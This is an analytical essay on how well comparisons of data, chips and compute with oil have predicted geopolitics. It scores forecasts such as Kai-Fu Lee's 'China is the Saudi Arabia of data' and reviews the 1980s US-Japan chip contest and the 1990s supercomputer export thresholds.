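# How well resource analogies have predicted the geopolitics of computing and AI

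## How a comparison with a resource becomes a forecast, and how to score it

A resource analogy is an argument that data, chips, computing power or AI models will affect politics as some known resource did. Oil is the usual choice because there is a long record from the twentieth century of what states do to get it and to keep it from others. Strategists have also used uranium, electricity and rare earths, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

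One of the best-known resource analogies came from Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China. On 16 September 2018, Lee told a forum that if data were the oil of the AI era, China would be its Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*, 2018). He predicted that China would match the United States in AI technology within five years.

The *source* of an analogy is the known thing a forecaster reasons from, in this case oil and Saudi Arabia's place in the oil trade. The *target* is the thing the forecaster reasons about, here the data that developers use to train AI. Lee applied a few features of the source to the target, and he explained them that month in a radio interview, WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018): AI had moved from research to application, China had far more data, and an algorithm trained on more data performs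 better. The predicted event is parity by September 2023. The forecast also depends heavily on an unstated premise, that American firms could neither get comparable data nor do without it, because oil would give Saudi Arabia no power over customers who could copy it.

The choice of source also affects the forecast. Saudi Arabia draws its power from selling oil abroad, but Lee expected China to use its data at home, so his comparison relied on abundance, not the ability to cut others off. On another occasion, according to Stanford Engineering, he said that "China is the new OPEC". OPEC is a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to limit output or raise prices, so a literal reader would expect China to ration data to foreigners, but Lee seems to have meant only that China had a lot of it.

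### From data and chips to a trained model

In a summary for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, Ben Buchanan reduces AI competition to three inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Buchanan calls the comparison of data with oil a trope and describes compute as the neglected input.

To train a model, developers collect text, images or records and run an algorithm that uses them to adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors built to do many calculations in parallel. A company such as Nvidia designs the chips. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints their circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Other plants supply fast memory and package the parts together. Thousands of finished chips then go into a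 data centre, whose owner uses them or rents them out by the hour as a cloud service. Training produces a file of weights, which the developer can keep private while selling access to the model, or publish as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

Some of these stages have many suppliers and some have one. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared them using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. As of July 2026, the use of frontier models, the most capable of their day, scored about 1,150 and cloud infrastructure scored 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, scored 4,174. Advanced packaging, where TSMC holds 90 percent of the market, scored 8,100, and lithography scored 10,000. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers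 need, comes even earlier in the supply chain and scored 9,804, because China produces about 99 percent of it.

Those figures mostly count firms, but for geopolitics the country is often the better unit. Akimitsu's index for the organisations that develop frontier models was around 490 in 2025 when each organisation was counted separately. With the organisations grouped by nationality, the index was about 5,500 in 2026 on provisional figures, because nearly all the organisations are American or Chinese.

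A stage with so few suppliers that one state can cut others off is a chokepoint. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists what a government can do along the chain: restrict exports of processors, manufacturing equipment, design software or materials, control access to cloud computing, screen investment, or sanction firms and their customers. Governments have already used several of these powers:

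- In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and put strict controls on the equipment for making them.
- China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.
- Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

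The last of these extends beyond the chip to the service. Export officials can block very little once a developer has published a model's weights.

### The properties that decide whether a comparison holds

A good is *rival* if one user's consumption takes it away from others, and *excludable* if a holder can keep others from it. Oil is both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is too, because a chip can do only so much work at a time and whoever holds it can unplug it to cut off other users. Data, algorithms and trained models can be copied at almost no cost. The paper rates compute high on excludability, data and trained models medium, and algorithms low. Data and trained models rate medium because a company can guard a file well enough until someone publishes or steals it.

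A good is *fungible* if any unit of it can replace any other. Fungibility gives oil a world price and lets buyers turn to another seller if one refuses them. Compute is only partly fungible. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) gives reasons why a futures contract in physical chips would struggle: a new generation arrives every 18 to 24 months, performance varies along several dimensions, and Nvidia's market share of over 80 percent lets it largely set the price. Futures in rented hours look more promising. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced futures in a standard unit, one hour of an Nvidia H100 chip at a set numerical precision, with fixed coefficients for converting other chips to that unit. The market needs these coefficients because compute is still far less fungible than crude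 oil.

A *stock* is what has been accumulated and keeps working, and a *flow* is what must keep arriving because users use it up. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) similarly distinguish goods whose supply an adversary can interrupt from things like nuclear weapons, which states do not need to keep buying. A cut-off does harm sooner when the good is a flow. An army without oil stops, while a data centre under a chip embargo keeps running the chips it has and falls behind gradually.

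The last property is ease of *substitution*. Ding and Dafoe's example is nitrate, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and the British blockade cut Germany off from it. Nitrate's importance alone would not have given Britain leverage over Germany. Ding and Dafoe define an asset's strategic level as the product of three factors: its importance, the side effects that private firms or single armed services fail to take into account, and the degree to which those effects favour one nation over its rivals. If any factor is near zero, so is the product. Machine guns are vital to infantry, but they are not strategic in this sense because most states can make or buy them.

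| | Rival? | Excludable? | Fungible? | Stock or flow? | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oil** | Yes | Yes, at the well or the port | Largely, within a grade | Flow | Few in the short run, more over decades |
| **Enriched uranium** | Yes | Yes, under guard and licence | Yes, at equal enrichment | Flow as reactor fuel, stock in a warhead | Plutonium for bombs, other fuels for power |
| **Data** | No | Until someone publishes or leaks it | Poorly: payment records cannot replace medical scans | Stock, though it goes stale | Sometimes public or machine-made data |
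| **AI chips** | Yes | Yes | Partly: speed, memory and software differ | Stock, with a life of some years | Older chips in larger numbers, at higher cost |
| **Cloud capacity** | Yes | Yes, by closing an account | Partly, more so with standard units | Flow: an idle hour is lost | Other providers, unless they answer to the same government |
| **Model weights** | No | Only while secret | Partly: competing models share many tasks | Stock | Another model of similar ability |

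None of the four targets matches oil on every property. Chips come close on the first two but differ on the fourth, while data differs on almost all of them. People can also misjudge the resource used for comparison. States scrambled for uranium ore in the 1940s, but Ding and Dafoe note that it later proved plentiful and fairly widespread.

There is also a difference in how a shortage does its damage, and the table does not capture it. Oil shocks work largely through price. Akimitsu points out that the effect of an input's price *p* on a product's unit cost *C* depends on the input's share of that cost, θ:

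∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p* = θ

Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price would then add about 0.1 percent to the cost, which nobody would notice, but running out of gallium would stop production. So a forecaster who reasons from the oil shocks of the 1970s to a painful rise in chip prices may be right that chipmaking is vulnerable but miss that the harm would come from a shortage rather than higher prices.

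### What counts as a forecast, and the two verdicts

Many resource analogies make no forecast. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many use the comparison to supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, or open bold proposals to discussion. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares compute with oil feature by feature (scarce, concentrated, controllable, useful in war and commerce) and makes a reasonable case, but it names no event or date, so later events cannot prove it wrong.

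To count, a forecast needs a named author, a date, an observable event and an explicit comparison with a resource. Most candidates fail because the event is too vague to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old long-range forecasts to grade and found many too loosely worded. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no level of accuracy that would count as reliable. The usual standard is the clairvoyance test, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) apply in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A forecasting question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it means.

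Lee's forecast shows why the exact statement has to stay fixed, since sources report it differently and a friendly or hostile scorer could choose the version that suits them. Gao and Wu report that he predicted China would be on an equal footing with the United States in five years. In NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, the forecast is that China's sophistication in business AI could surpass America's in as few as two years. Fortune (2018) summarised his book as saying that China would overtake the United States within a decade and that smaller countries would have to line up in rival blocs.

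Each qualifying forecast gets two verdicts. The *outcome verdict* records whether the event happened, partly happened, did not happen or is not yet due, or whether the forecast is too vague to judge. The last category is necessary because a phrase like "equal footing" can seem observable but prove hard to check. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) provides a precedent for "partly happened". It graded 81 predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020, and its assessors could give fractions of a point because a system might arrive with one predicted function but not another.

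The *mechanism verdict* records whether the event happened for the reason the analogy implied. Suppose someone had predicted in 2021 that AI chips would soon jump in price because their makers would hold back output as OPEC does. *AI Token Futures Market* puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000 before the shortage of 2023 and over $40,000 during it. The predicted jump happened, but a rush of demand caused the shortage, not a pact among sellers, so a government that had prepared for a cartel would have prepared for the wrong problem. Scoring the outcome alone would have made the OPEC comparison look sound and encouraged people to trust the next forecast drawn from it. If the event did not happen, there is no mechanism to confirm, but it is still worth asking which step in the argument failed.

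Both verdicts need a baseline, and the natural one is a forecast that a ranking of countries will stay the same or that a trend will continue. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, so a forecaster who reasoned from oil in 2018 that demand for compute would grow deserves no credit. In Tetlock's earlier work, experts struggled to do better than simple extrapolation on leadership turnover, policy changes and economic indicators. Expertise did help with some slow-moving questions. Over horizons of up to 25 years, specialists were better than generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. To account for easy predictions, a grading exercise on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes rated each prediction's difficulty, meaning how far it departed from what seemed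 obvious at the time.

### Why famous forecasts cannot give a hit rate

The sample of verdicts cannot show how often resource analogies are right. People remember a forecast because the phrase was catchy, or because it came true or failed badly, and nobody knows how many duller ones they have forgotten. The remembered forecasts are not independent either, since ten commentators repeating Lee's line are not ten tests of it. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on selected examples, with optimists listing prescient forecasts and sceptics listing flops. The blogger Dan Luu tried to avoid this problem by grading the futurists on a Wikipedia list. All of them did poorly, so Luu added better forecasters from memory for contrast, and admitted that this reintroduced bias. Prominent cases are more useful for seeing where in an argument a comparison was accurate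 or failed.

How leniently predictions are graded can affect the score more than anything else. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or off by only a year or two. Luu checked the same list and got 7 percent. To guard against this, Kott and Perconti had four to ten assessors, all senior technologists working for the US Army, grade each statement independently, and then adjudicated where the grades differed. They also left out strategic questions and considered only whether a technology existed, which is much easier to settle than why a government acted as it did.

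Another problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. *Postdiction* gives the example of Nixon's visit to China, after which people overestimated how well they had predicted the restoration of relations. The bias threatens the mechanism verdict most, because anyone who knows the outcome can find some feature of oil that fits it. The best protection is probably to hold forecasters to the premises they stated at the time and to ask what an informed reader would have expected then.

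That second step appears to help. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of about 59 percent under hindsight instructions. When the experimenters then asked the same people to judge as if they did not yet know the outcome, the average fell to about 49 percent. However, *Postdiction* describes the bias as hard to correct, and a scorer working in 2026 knows much more about the outcomes of these forecasts than the laboratory participants knew about theirs.

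## The earlier chip contests: Japan in the 1980s and supercomputers in the 1990s

Chip executives were comparing computing with oil decades before governments competed over AI chips. In 1981 Jerry Sanders, who ran the American chipmaker AMD, called semiconductor technology "the crude oil of the '80's", according to Skornia's *A Case Study in Realizing the American Dream* (1984). Skornia was AMD's general counsel in 1981, so the date is an insider's later recollection, but no earlier use of the phrase seems to be documented. Chris Miller's history *Chip War*, as quoted by the petroleum geologists' association AAPG, gives a longer version, in which Sanders adds that "the people who control the crude oil will control the electronics industry".

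Skornia argued that whoever could corner the supply of chips, as OPEC had cornered oil in the 1970s, would gain disproportionate power in world business. American law barred US chipmakers from forming a cartel, so Skornia thought the most likely "OPEC of semiconductors" was Japan, whose big electronics firms made both chips and the computers that used them. But Skornia also pointed out that without a cartel, producers of crude had never earned much, while refiners and distributors such as the Rockefellers grew rich. In electronics, the companies that turned chips into computers were in the refiners' position.

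### Japan's lead in memory chips

The alarm centred on dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. Each new generation stored four times as much as the last. By Skornia's figures, Japanese firms took about 5 percent of the American market for the 4K chip in the mid-1970s, 40 percent for the 16K chip at its height, and 70 percent for the 64K chip. The Cato Institute puts their share of the world market in 1981 at 38 percent for the 16K and 70 percent for the 64K. American makers had invested too little during the recession of 1974–75 and could not keep up when demand recovered. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, a large customer, published data showing that Japanese chips were about ten times better in quality.

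Industry executives foresaw Japan's gains in memory chips without comparing chips to oil. In March 1977, at the dinner where American executives founded the Semiconductor Industry Association, Intel's Robert Noyce warned that Japan could go from 5 percent of the memory market to the 40 percent it already held in colour televisions. Skornia reports that Japan reached that share of the 16K market within two years. Noyce had reasoned from another manufactured product, and came close on both the number and the cause. Sanders also judged the market well, telling visiting trade officials in late 1981 that "it's all over for the 64K". The oil comparison added the claim that such a market share would bring lasting power over those who had to buy the chips.

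Many people found that claim plausible as the figures got worse. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan puts Japan's share of the whole semiconductor market at about 25 percent in 1980. The American share fell from almost 62 percent in 1980 to 37 percent in 1989, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*. Analysts called DRAM a "technology driver", meaning that chipmakers needed it to stay good at making other chips. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *Strategy and Circumstance*, recall "shrill cries" in the policy literature of the time, most of which urged the United States to imitate Japan.

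Shintaro Ishihara, a Japanese legislator, extended the argument to military affairs in *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989). He told Time in an interview, *Teaching Japan to Say No*, that Japan could drastically change the world balance of power by selling advanced chips to the Soviet Union, and admitted that even he found the idea provocative. The New York Review of Books quotes his hope that Japanese technology "could force the military superpowers to compromise and live in harmony".

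Ishihara was right that the Soviet Union needed chips. It had built atomic bombs and launched the first satellite, but it never mastered computing, as Miller says in EconoFact's *Are Semiconductors the New Oil* (2022). Ishihara's argument was weaker on Japan's freedom to sell. Japan belonged to CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. McLoughlin and Fergusson note in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) that CoCom could block exports from a member state. To supply the Soviet Union with chips, Japan would have had to break with the allies who protected it. It never tried, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

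### The 1986 agreement and the return of American firms

Washington treated the problem as a trade problem. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* dates the formal complaints to 1985, when the industry association petitioned against Japanese import barriers and the memory maker Micron accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling below fair value. The two governments signed an agreement on 2 September 1986. As *The Fab* describes the public text, Japanese firms would stop selling DRAM and one other kind of memory in the United States below "fair market values" calculated by the US Commerce Department, and Tokyo would monitor its producers. American negotiators also wanted Japan to buy more foreign chips. In 1987, dissatisfied with the results, Washington moved to impose 100 percent duties on Japanese goods worth $300 million a year. Tech Monitor criticised the move at the time as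 likely to hurt American firms too.

The agreement made the rivalry more like OPEC than anything Japanese firms had done on their own. A price floor with a government monitoring the producers works partly like a cartel, and here the customer's government had asked for it. A floor also helps sellers that are not bound by it, as South Korean firms were not, and by 1993 Samsung had become the largest DRAM maker. It is hard to separate the floor's effect on that rise from the effect of Samsung's own heavy investment.

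In the late 1970s, South Koreans called semiconductors the "rice" of the electronics industry, a staple that everything else would need (Korea Information Society, 2017). This comparison proved more accurate than oil in one respect, because a country can start making chips, as it can start growing rice, but cannot create oil fields. By 2017, chips made up 16 percent of South Korea's exports.

American firms recovered too, mostly outside memory. The Cato Institute observed that even in 1981 Japan had made less progress in logic chips, which process data rather than store it. *The Wilson Quarterly* argues that the American industry's fragmented structure, a handicap in DRAM, became an advantage. Langlois and Steinmueller write that Charles Ferguson, one of the most alarmed writers of the 1980s, had essentially recanted by 1993.

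Japan did come to dominate memory chips, but that dominance did not give it lasting leverage. An oil field can keep producing for decades, whereas a DRAM maker had to win its position again every few years, with each new generation of chips, against anyone who had the capital and engineers to build a plant. Skornia's reservation about refiners has held up better than the saying itself. Sanders's own sentence is too vague to score, since he never said what "control" of the electronics industry would look like.

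### Ding and Dafoe's account of strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe illustrate their formula with this rivalry because Americans argued so much at the time about which technologies were strategic, and because enough years have passed to judge who was right. The formula multiplies an asset's importance by its side effects, or *externalities*, and by how far those favour one nation. They describe three ways an externality can arise, which they call logics.

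- The **cumulative** logic covers goods with high barriers to entry, where experience, scale or a head start keeps newcomers out. Their example is aircraft engines, in which China's firms still lagged despite government support.
- The **infrastructure** logic covers technologies that raise productivity across a whole economy or military, so that no single investor collects the full benefit. American railways between 1850 and 1890 did this.
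- The **dependency** logic covers essential goods with few substitutes and few suppliers, which leaves a country open to a cut-off, as Germany was with nitrate.

The paper scores each example one or zero on each of the three factors. Steel since the 1990s scores one for importance but zero on the other two, because its technology has become standard and spreads easily. ITER, the international fusion project, is important and has enormous barriers to entry, but it scores zero on the last factor because 35 nations would share the gains. Aircraft engines score one on all three.

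Oil and integrated circuits both qualify under every logic, so by this account Sanders's comparison was reasonable. But knowing that chips in general qualify does little to help a government judge the danger from one country's share of one kind of chip.

The logics can also conflict. When Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, oil would make the ships faster and extend their range, but Britain would have to replace its own coal with oil from distant countries.

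### False alarms and missed dangers

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the US government, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe searched this literature for assets wrongly labeled strategic and for strategic assets that people missed.

One false alarm came from counting everything that high-tech industries sold as high technology. A 1986 Commerce Department report found a $2.6 billion trade deficit in these industries, which led to a series of councils and commissions. The figure included cash registers and weighing scales because they fell under "Office and Computing Machines". Counting only high-tech products turned a $17 billion deficit for 1985–88 into a $3.5 billion surplus.

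The machine-tool restraints did more direct harm. Machine tools cut and shape parts, including parts for weapons, and in 1986 Washington declared the entire industry strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports from Japan and other countries. Many of the tools were standard models made in several countries. The restraints held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were starting to reduce American dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe argue that officials should have concentrated on narrow categories that Japan dominated, such as grinders for ceramics.

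In November 1988 Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre that American missiles and rockets needed, announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. Certifying a replacement would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last. The government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep the plant open. Almost nobody had seen the danger. The search that an analogy with OPEC would suggest, for foreign suppliers with too much power, would have missed Avtex because it was an American firm. Pentagon planners had ranked technologies by their value to weapons, and a textile fibre did not stand out on that measure.

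Officials recognised that software was important but misunderstood the kind of problem it posed. By the mid-1980s, Pentagon weapons systems used about 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon tried to impose a common language, Ada, but the responsible office's budget peaked at $7 million, and the Air Force sent nobody to a conference on standardisation. Ada also isolated military programmers from commercial software, which was improving faster. No foreign government was withholding anything the Pentagon needed. The benefits of a shared standard were spread across the services, and each service preferred to run its own projects.

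Officials rightly protected supercomputers more actively than steel, a far larger industry, because building one generation of supercomputer helped a firm build the next.

Ding and Dafoe write that the case illustrates their framework's usefulness but does not test its causal claim, that states which identify strategic assets better will gain wealth and power. The outcome had other causes, since Japan's economic troubles weakened its machine-tool industry and removed the long-term danger regardless of what Washington did. They also concede that false alarms are easy to find, since lobbyists call everything strategic, and regard missed dangers as the harder test. Caution is also warranted because they chose and classified the examples decades later, when they knew how the rivalry had ended, and nobody has shown that officials using the formula in 1985 would have given rayon a high score.

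### Supercomputer thresholds in the 1990s

With supercomputers, the question was instead whether a government can keep a rival below a certain level of computing power. The United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales to third countries. They worried chiefly about nuclear weapons, because a state with data from real tests can use a fast computer to simulate explosions and improve its weapons with fewer tests or none.

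American officials drew the line in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 they also sorted countries into four tiers. Allies could buy freely and states such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The hard cases were in tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. McLoughlin and Fergusson, analysts at the Congressional Research Service, record how the line moved:

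| Date of rule or announcement | Speed above which an export needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | Tier 3: 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 | Tier 3: 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 | Tier 3: 20,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | Tier 3: 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Tier 3: 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 |

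The performance limit for selling a computer to a civilian buyer in China without a licence rose 27-fold between January 1996 and January 2002, doubling about every 15 months. The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium processor, because a popular server with 32 Itaniums ran at about 190,000 MTOPS. In 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 rule.

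The 1996 thresholds drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. They assessed which machines a government could realistically track, considering a computer's power, its size, how easily an owner could upgrade it, how many units the maker had sold, whether resellers handled it, and what the cheapest version cost. A room-sized machine that the maker sells directly to a few dozen customers is easy to track, but when dealers sell a small machine by the thousand, its maker may no longer know after two years where the older units have gone. They concluded that governments could no longer control machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and would be unable to control those up to 7,000 by 1997.

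A follow-up, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), set out three conditions for controls to work. There must be important security problems that only high-performance computers can solve well, rival countries must have the skill to work on those problems, and the machines must have features that make control possible. The conditions are separate, so a control can fail even when the hardware is scarce. For instance, the Energy Department found in 1998 that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers, while China's more advanced programme had the most to gain from faster machines.

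*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the 1995 study offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed what rival countries could do with them, although the government had asked for that assessment. GAO also found only a few competing foreign makers, in Japan, Germany and Britain, all under similar export controls. It concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, had made much the same argument against decontrol. If they were right, American machines had become "widely available" partly because the US government let American firms sell them.

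Enforcement was poor even for machines above the line. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained IBM computers without a licence, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine. The laboratory's head of computational mathematics was a co-author of a paper on whether such machines could be controlled (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994, in *High-Performance Computing*).

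### How clusters got round the limits

Clusters weakened the limits in a way that better enforcement could not fix. A user can link many ordinary computers, divide a problem among them and combine the results, instead of buying one fast machine. Each computer can fall below the threshold and need no licence, while the cluster as a whole exceeds it. The method suits problems that split into independent parts, but works less well when the parts must keep exchanging data, because the processors then spend their time waiting for the network.

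In 1999 a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were clustering lower-end machines, and the Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded that clustering weakened control even where governments could still restrict large stand-alone computers. There was little evidence of harm, however. When GAO asked agencies in 1998 for cases in which a country of concern had boosted exported American machines past the legal limit, they could cite none.

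Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the think tank CSIS all recommended dropping MTOPS. One alternative was to restrict the fast switches and cables that connect the computers in a cluster, but critics replied that most of this equipment was cheap and available abroad. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, adopted a new measure in weighted teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second. This changed the unit, but the controls still relied on a speed threshold that engineers would eventually exceed.

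Goodman and colleagues were right about the direction. Their date of 1997 is harder to judge, because they never defined "widely available" precisely and GAO disputed the claim at the time. They were more clearly right about the mechanism, because mass-market processors and clustering did undermine the thresholds.

### What the two contests suggested about AI chips

The oil comparison returned after Washington restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Fortune (2024) called the semiconductor the prize of the 21st century, as oil had been of the 20th. The contest with Japan was a more useful precedent than oil in one respect, because it showed that the danger usually lies in a narrow part of an industry. "Chips" is too broad a category now, as "machine tools" was in 1986. Akimitsu's figures likewise show a monopoly in advanced lithography but a much more open market in cloud services.

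However, Japan's experience misleadingly suggested that a lead in chips lasts about a decade before a newcomer builds better plants. Samsung could enter DRAM by investing heavily in a product whose standards were public. A newcomer to advanced AI chips also needs ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's packaging or an equivalent, and software that developers will accept. The politics also differ. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* points out that Japan never had China's military ambitions and that America's peer competitor in the 1980s was the Soviet Union. Washington could press Japan, an ally, into accepting price floors and monitoring, but it has no such leverage over Beijing.

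The supercomputer episode correctly suggested that any fixed limit on computing speed would quickly become outdated and that buyers would try to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It also gave good reason to expect smuggling, since AI chips are small, numerous and easy to resell, the features Goodman and colleagues associated with loss of control.

A forecaster who reasoned from the MTOPS limits would have overestimated how easily clusters could defeat AI chip controls. Clustering defeated the MTOPS limits in the 1990s by letting ordinary office processors do the work of a rare machine. Developers of frontier models already train them on clusters of thousands of the best chips, so a rival with weaker chips needs an even larger cluster, with more electricity and networking, to do the same work. Consumer demand also did much to bring supercomputer speeds to desktop computers. Few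 households need a chip comparable to a data-centre AI chip, although graphics cards for games come fairly close.

Before the 2022 export controls, Ding and Dafoe drew a more specific warning from their framework. American firms held about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment, which gave Washington leverage over China. But toolmakers stay ahead by selling as much as they can and spending the revenue on the next generation of tools. Cutting off Chinese customers would exploit China's dependence but weaken the American firms' cumulative advantage, and European and Japanese toolmakers could take the lost sales.

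## Data as oil, and China as its Saudi Arabia

By the 2010s, data had replaced chips as the usual comparison with oil. The phrase "data is the new oil" comes from marketing. The British mathematician Clive Humby, whose firm had helped build the supermarket Tesco's loyalty card, made it the title of a 2006 speech to American advertisers, according to *Data as a commodity*, a page from the ICO, the UK's data regulator. A marketer who repeated the phrase that November explained that crude oil is worth little until someone turns it into petrol or plastic, and that data likewise needs refining. This version of the analogy was not about governments or cutting off supplies.

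The comparison became political in May 2017 with The Economist's *The world’s most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data*. The magazine likened Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to the oil barons, and cited the American government's break-up of Standard Oil as the precedent. It argued that the data giants were less likely than earlier incumbents to lose out to a start-up or a sudden change in technology. It doubted that a break-up would work this time, because a company with more data can improve its product, attract more users and so collect still more data. Instead, it wanted regulators to consider data when judging mergers, and to make companies share some of it.

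"Less likely" is too vague to score, but the biggest test since then counted against the argument. OpenAI had no search engine or social network when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google had to catch up. OpenAI did rely on Microsoft's money and data centres, so being a giant still helped, but not mainly because of user records.

The magazine knew the comparison was imperfect. Its briefing, which Low (2017) excerpted in *Why the World's Most Valuable Resource Is No Longer Oil, But Data*, said that digital information, unlike oil, is "non-rivalrous". The BBC's *Data is not the new oil* objected that oil is finite while data is superabundant.

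### Lee's argument, premise by premise

Kai-Fu Lee applied the comparison to countries. In December 2017, before the line about Saudi Arabia, he and Paul Triolo of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that China's data advantage would be "insurmountable" for other countries. According to Axios' *New paper*, they estimated that Chinese people paid for goods by phone 50 times as much as Americans did and used shared bicycles 300 times as much.

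Lee gave a fuller version in a talk to an American foreign-policy think tank, Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is now a matter of application. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large numbers of examples, was the only real breakthrough in the field's 62 years. Companies could make money for years by applying it, and for that they needed competent engineers more than geniuses.
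2. Application depends on data. A company gains more from extra data than from hiring three brilliant scientists.
3. China has the most data. It has three to four times as many users as the United States, and each leaves three to four times as many records, which Lee multiplied to get a tenfold advantage.
4. A Chinese company with the same skill and funding will therefore build better AI, and China will draw level or lead.

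Lee was more careful about the first premise than the slogan suggests. He said it "may very well be wrong" and that the United States would probably lead if another breakthrough came. He also thought China was already ahead at making money from AI but "still substantially behind" in the technology.

His examples were mostly systems that use many similar records to predict one thing, such as whether a borrower will default or which advertisement a user will click. Having more loan records does give a lender an advantage, but the argument was much weaker for a system that had to write, translate and program.

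### Three deadlines, scored separately

Each version of Lee's forecast should be judged separately. The ten-year version comes from *Data Sheet—How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Pressman and Chandler, 2018), Fortune's summary of his book.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome verdict | Mechanism verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's business AI could surpass America's in as few as two years (NYU Tandon) | 2020 | Too vague to judge | None possible |
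| China will be on an equal footing in AI technology in five years (Gao and Wu) | September 2023 | Did not happen | Failed, mainly at the first premise |
| China will overtake the United States within a decade (Pressman and Chandler) | September 2028 | Not yet due | Data looks unlikely to be the reason |

The two-year forecast was hard to prove wrong, because "could" and "as few as" allow for any result. Lee had some evidence that China was doing well commercially. Chinese companies had received 48 percent of the venture capital invested in AI the year before, against 38 percent for American ones, Stanford Engineering reported in January 2019. But investment is different from sophistication, which the forecast gave no way to measure.

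Lee's own later remarks are good evidence against the five-year forecast. In March 2024 he said his new company, 01.AI, had cut its gap with American companies such as OpenAI from eight years to less than twelve months in about a year (Fortune, 2024). Two months later he said in an interview that China had not yet had its "ChatGPT moment", because no Chinese chatbot had been good enough (Fortune, 2024). If a leading Chinese developer was still most of a year behind in March 2024, the two countries were not on an equal footing the previous September. In a January 2025 retrospective in The Wire China, Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, called the prediction that China would lead "premature". A lenient scorer might give partial credit for face recognition, where Chinese companies were very strong, but Lee's forecast was about AI technology in general.

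The ten-year forecast may still come true. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Chan and Castillo (2026) that the gap between American and Chinese models is "narrow and fragile" (*As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology*).

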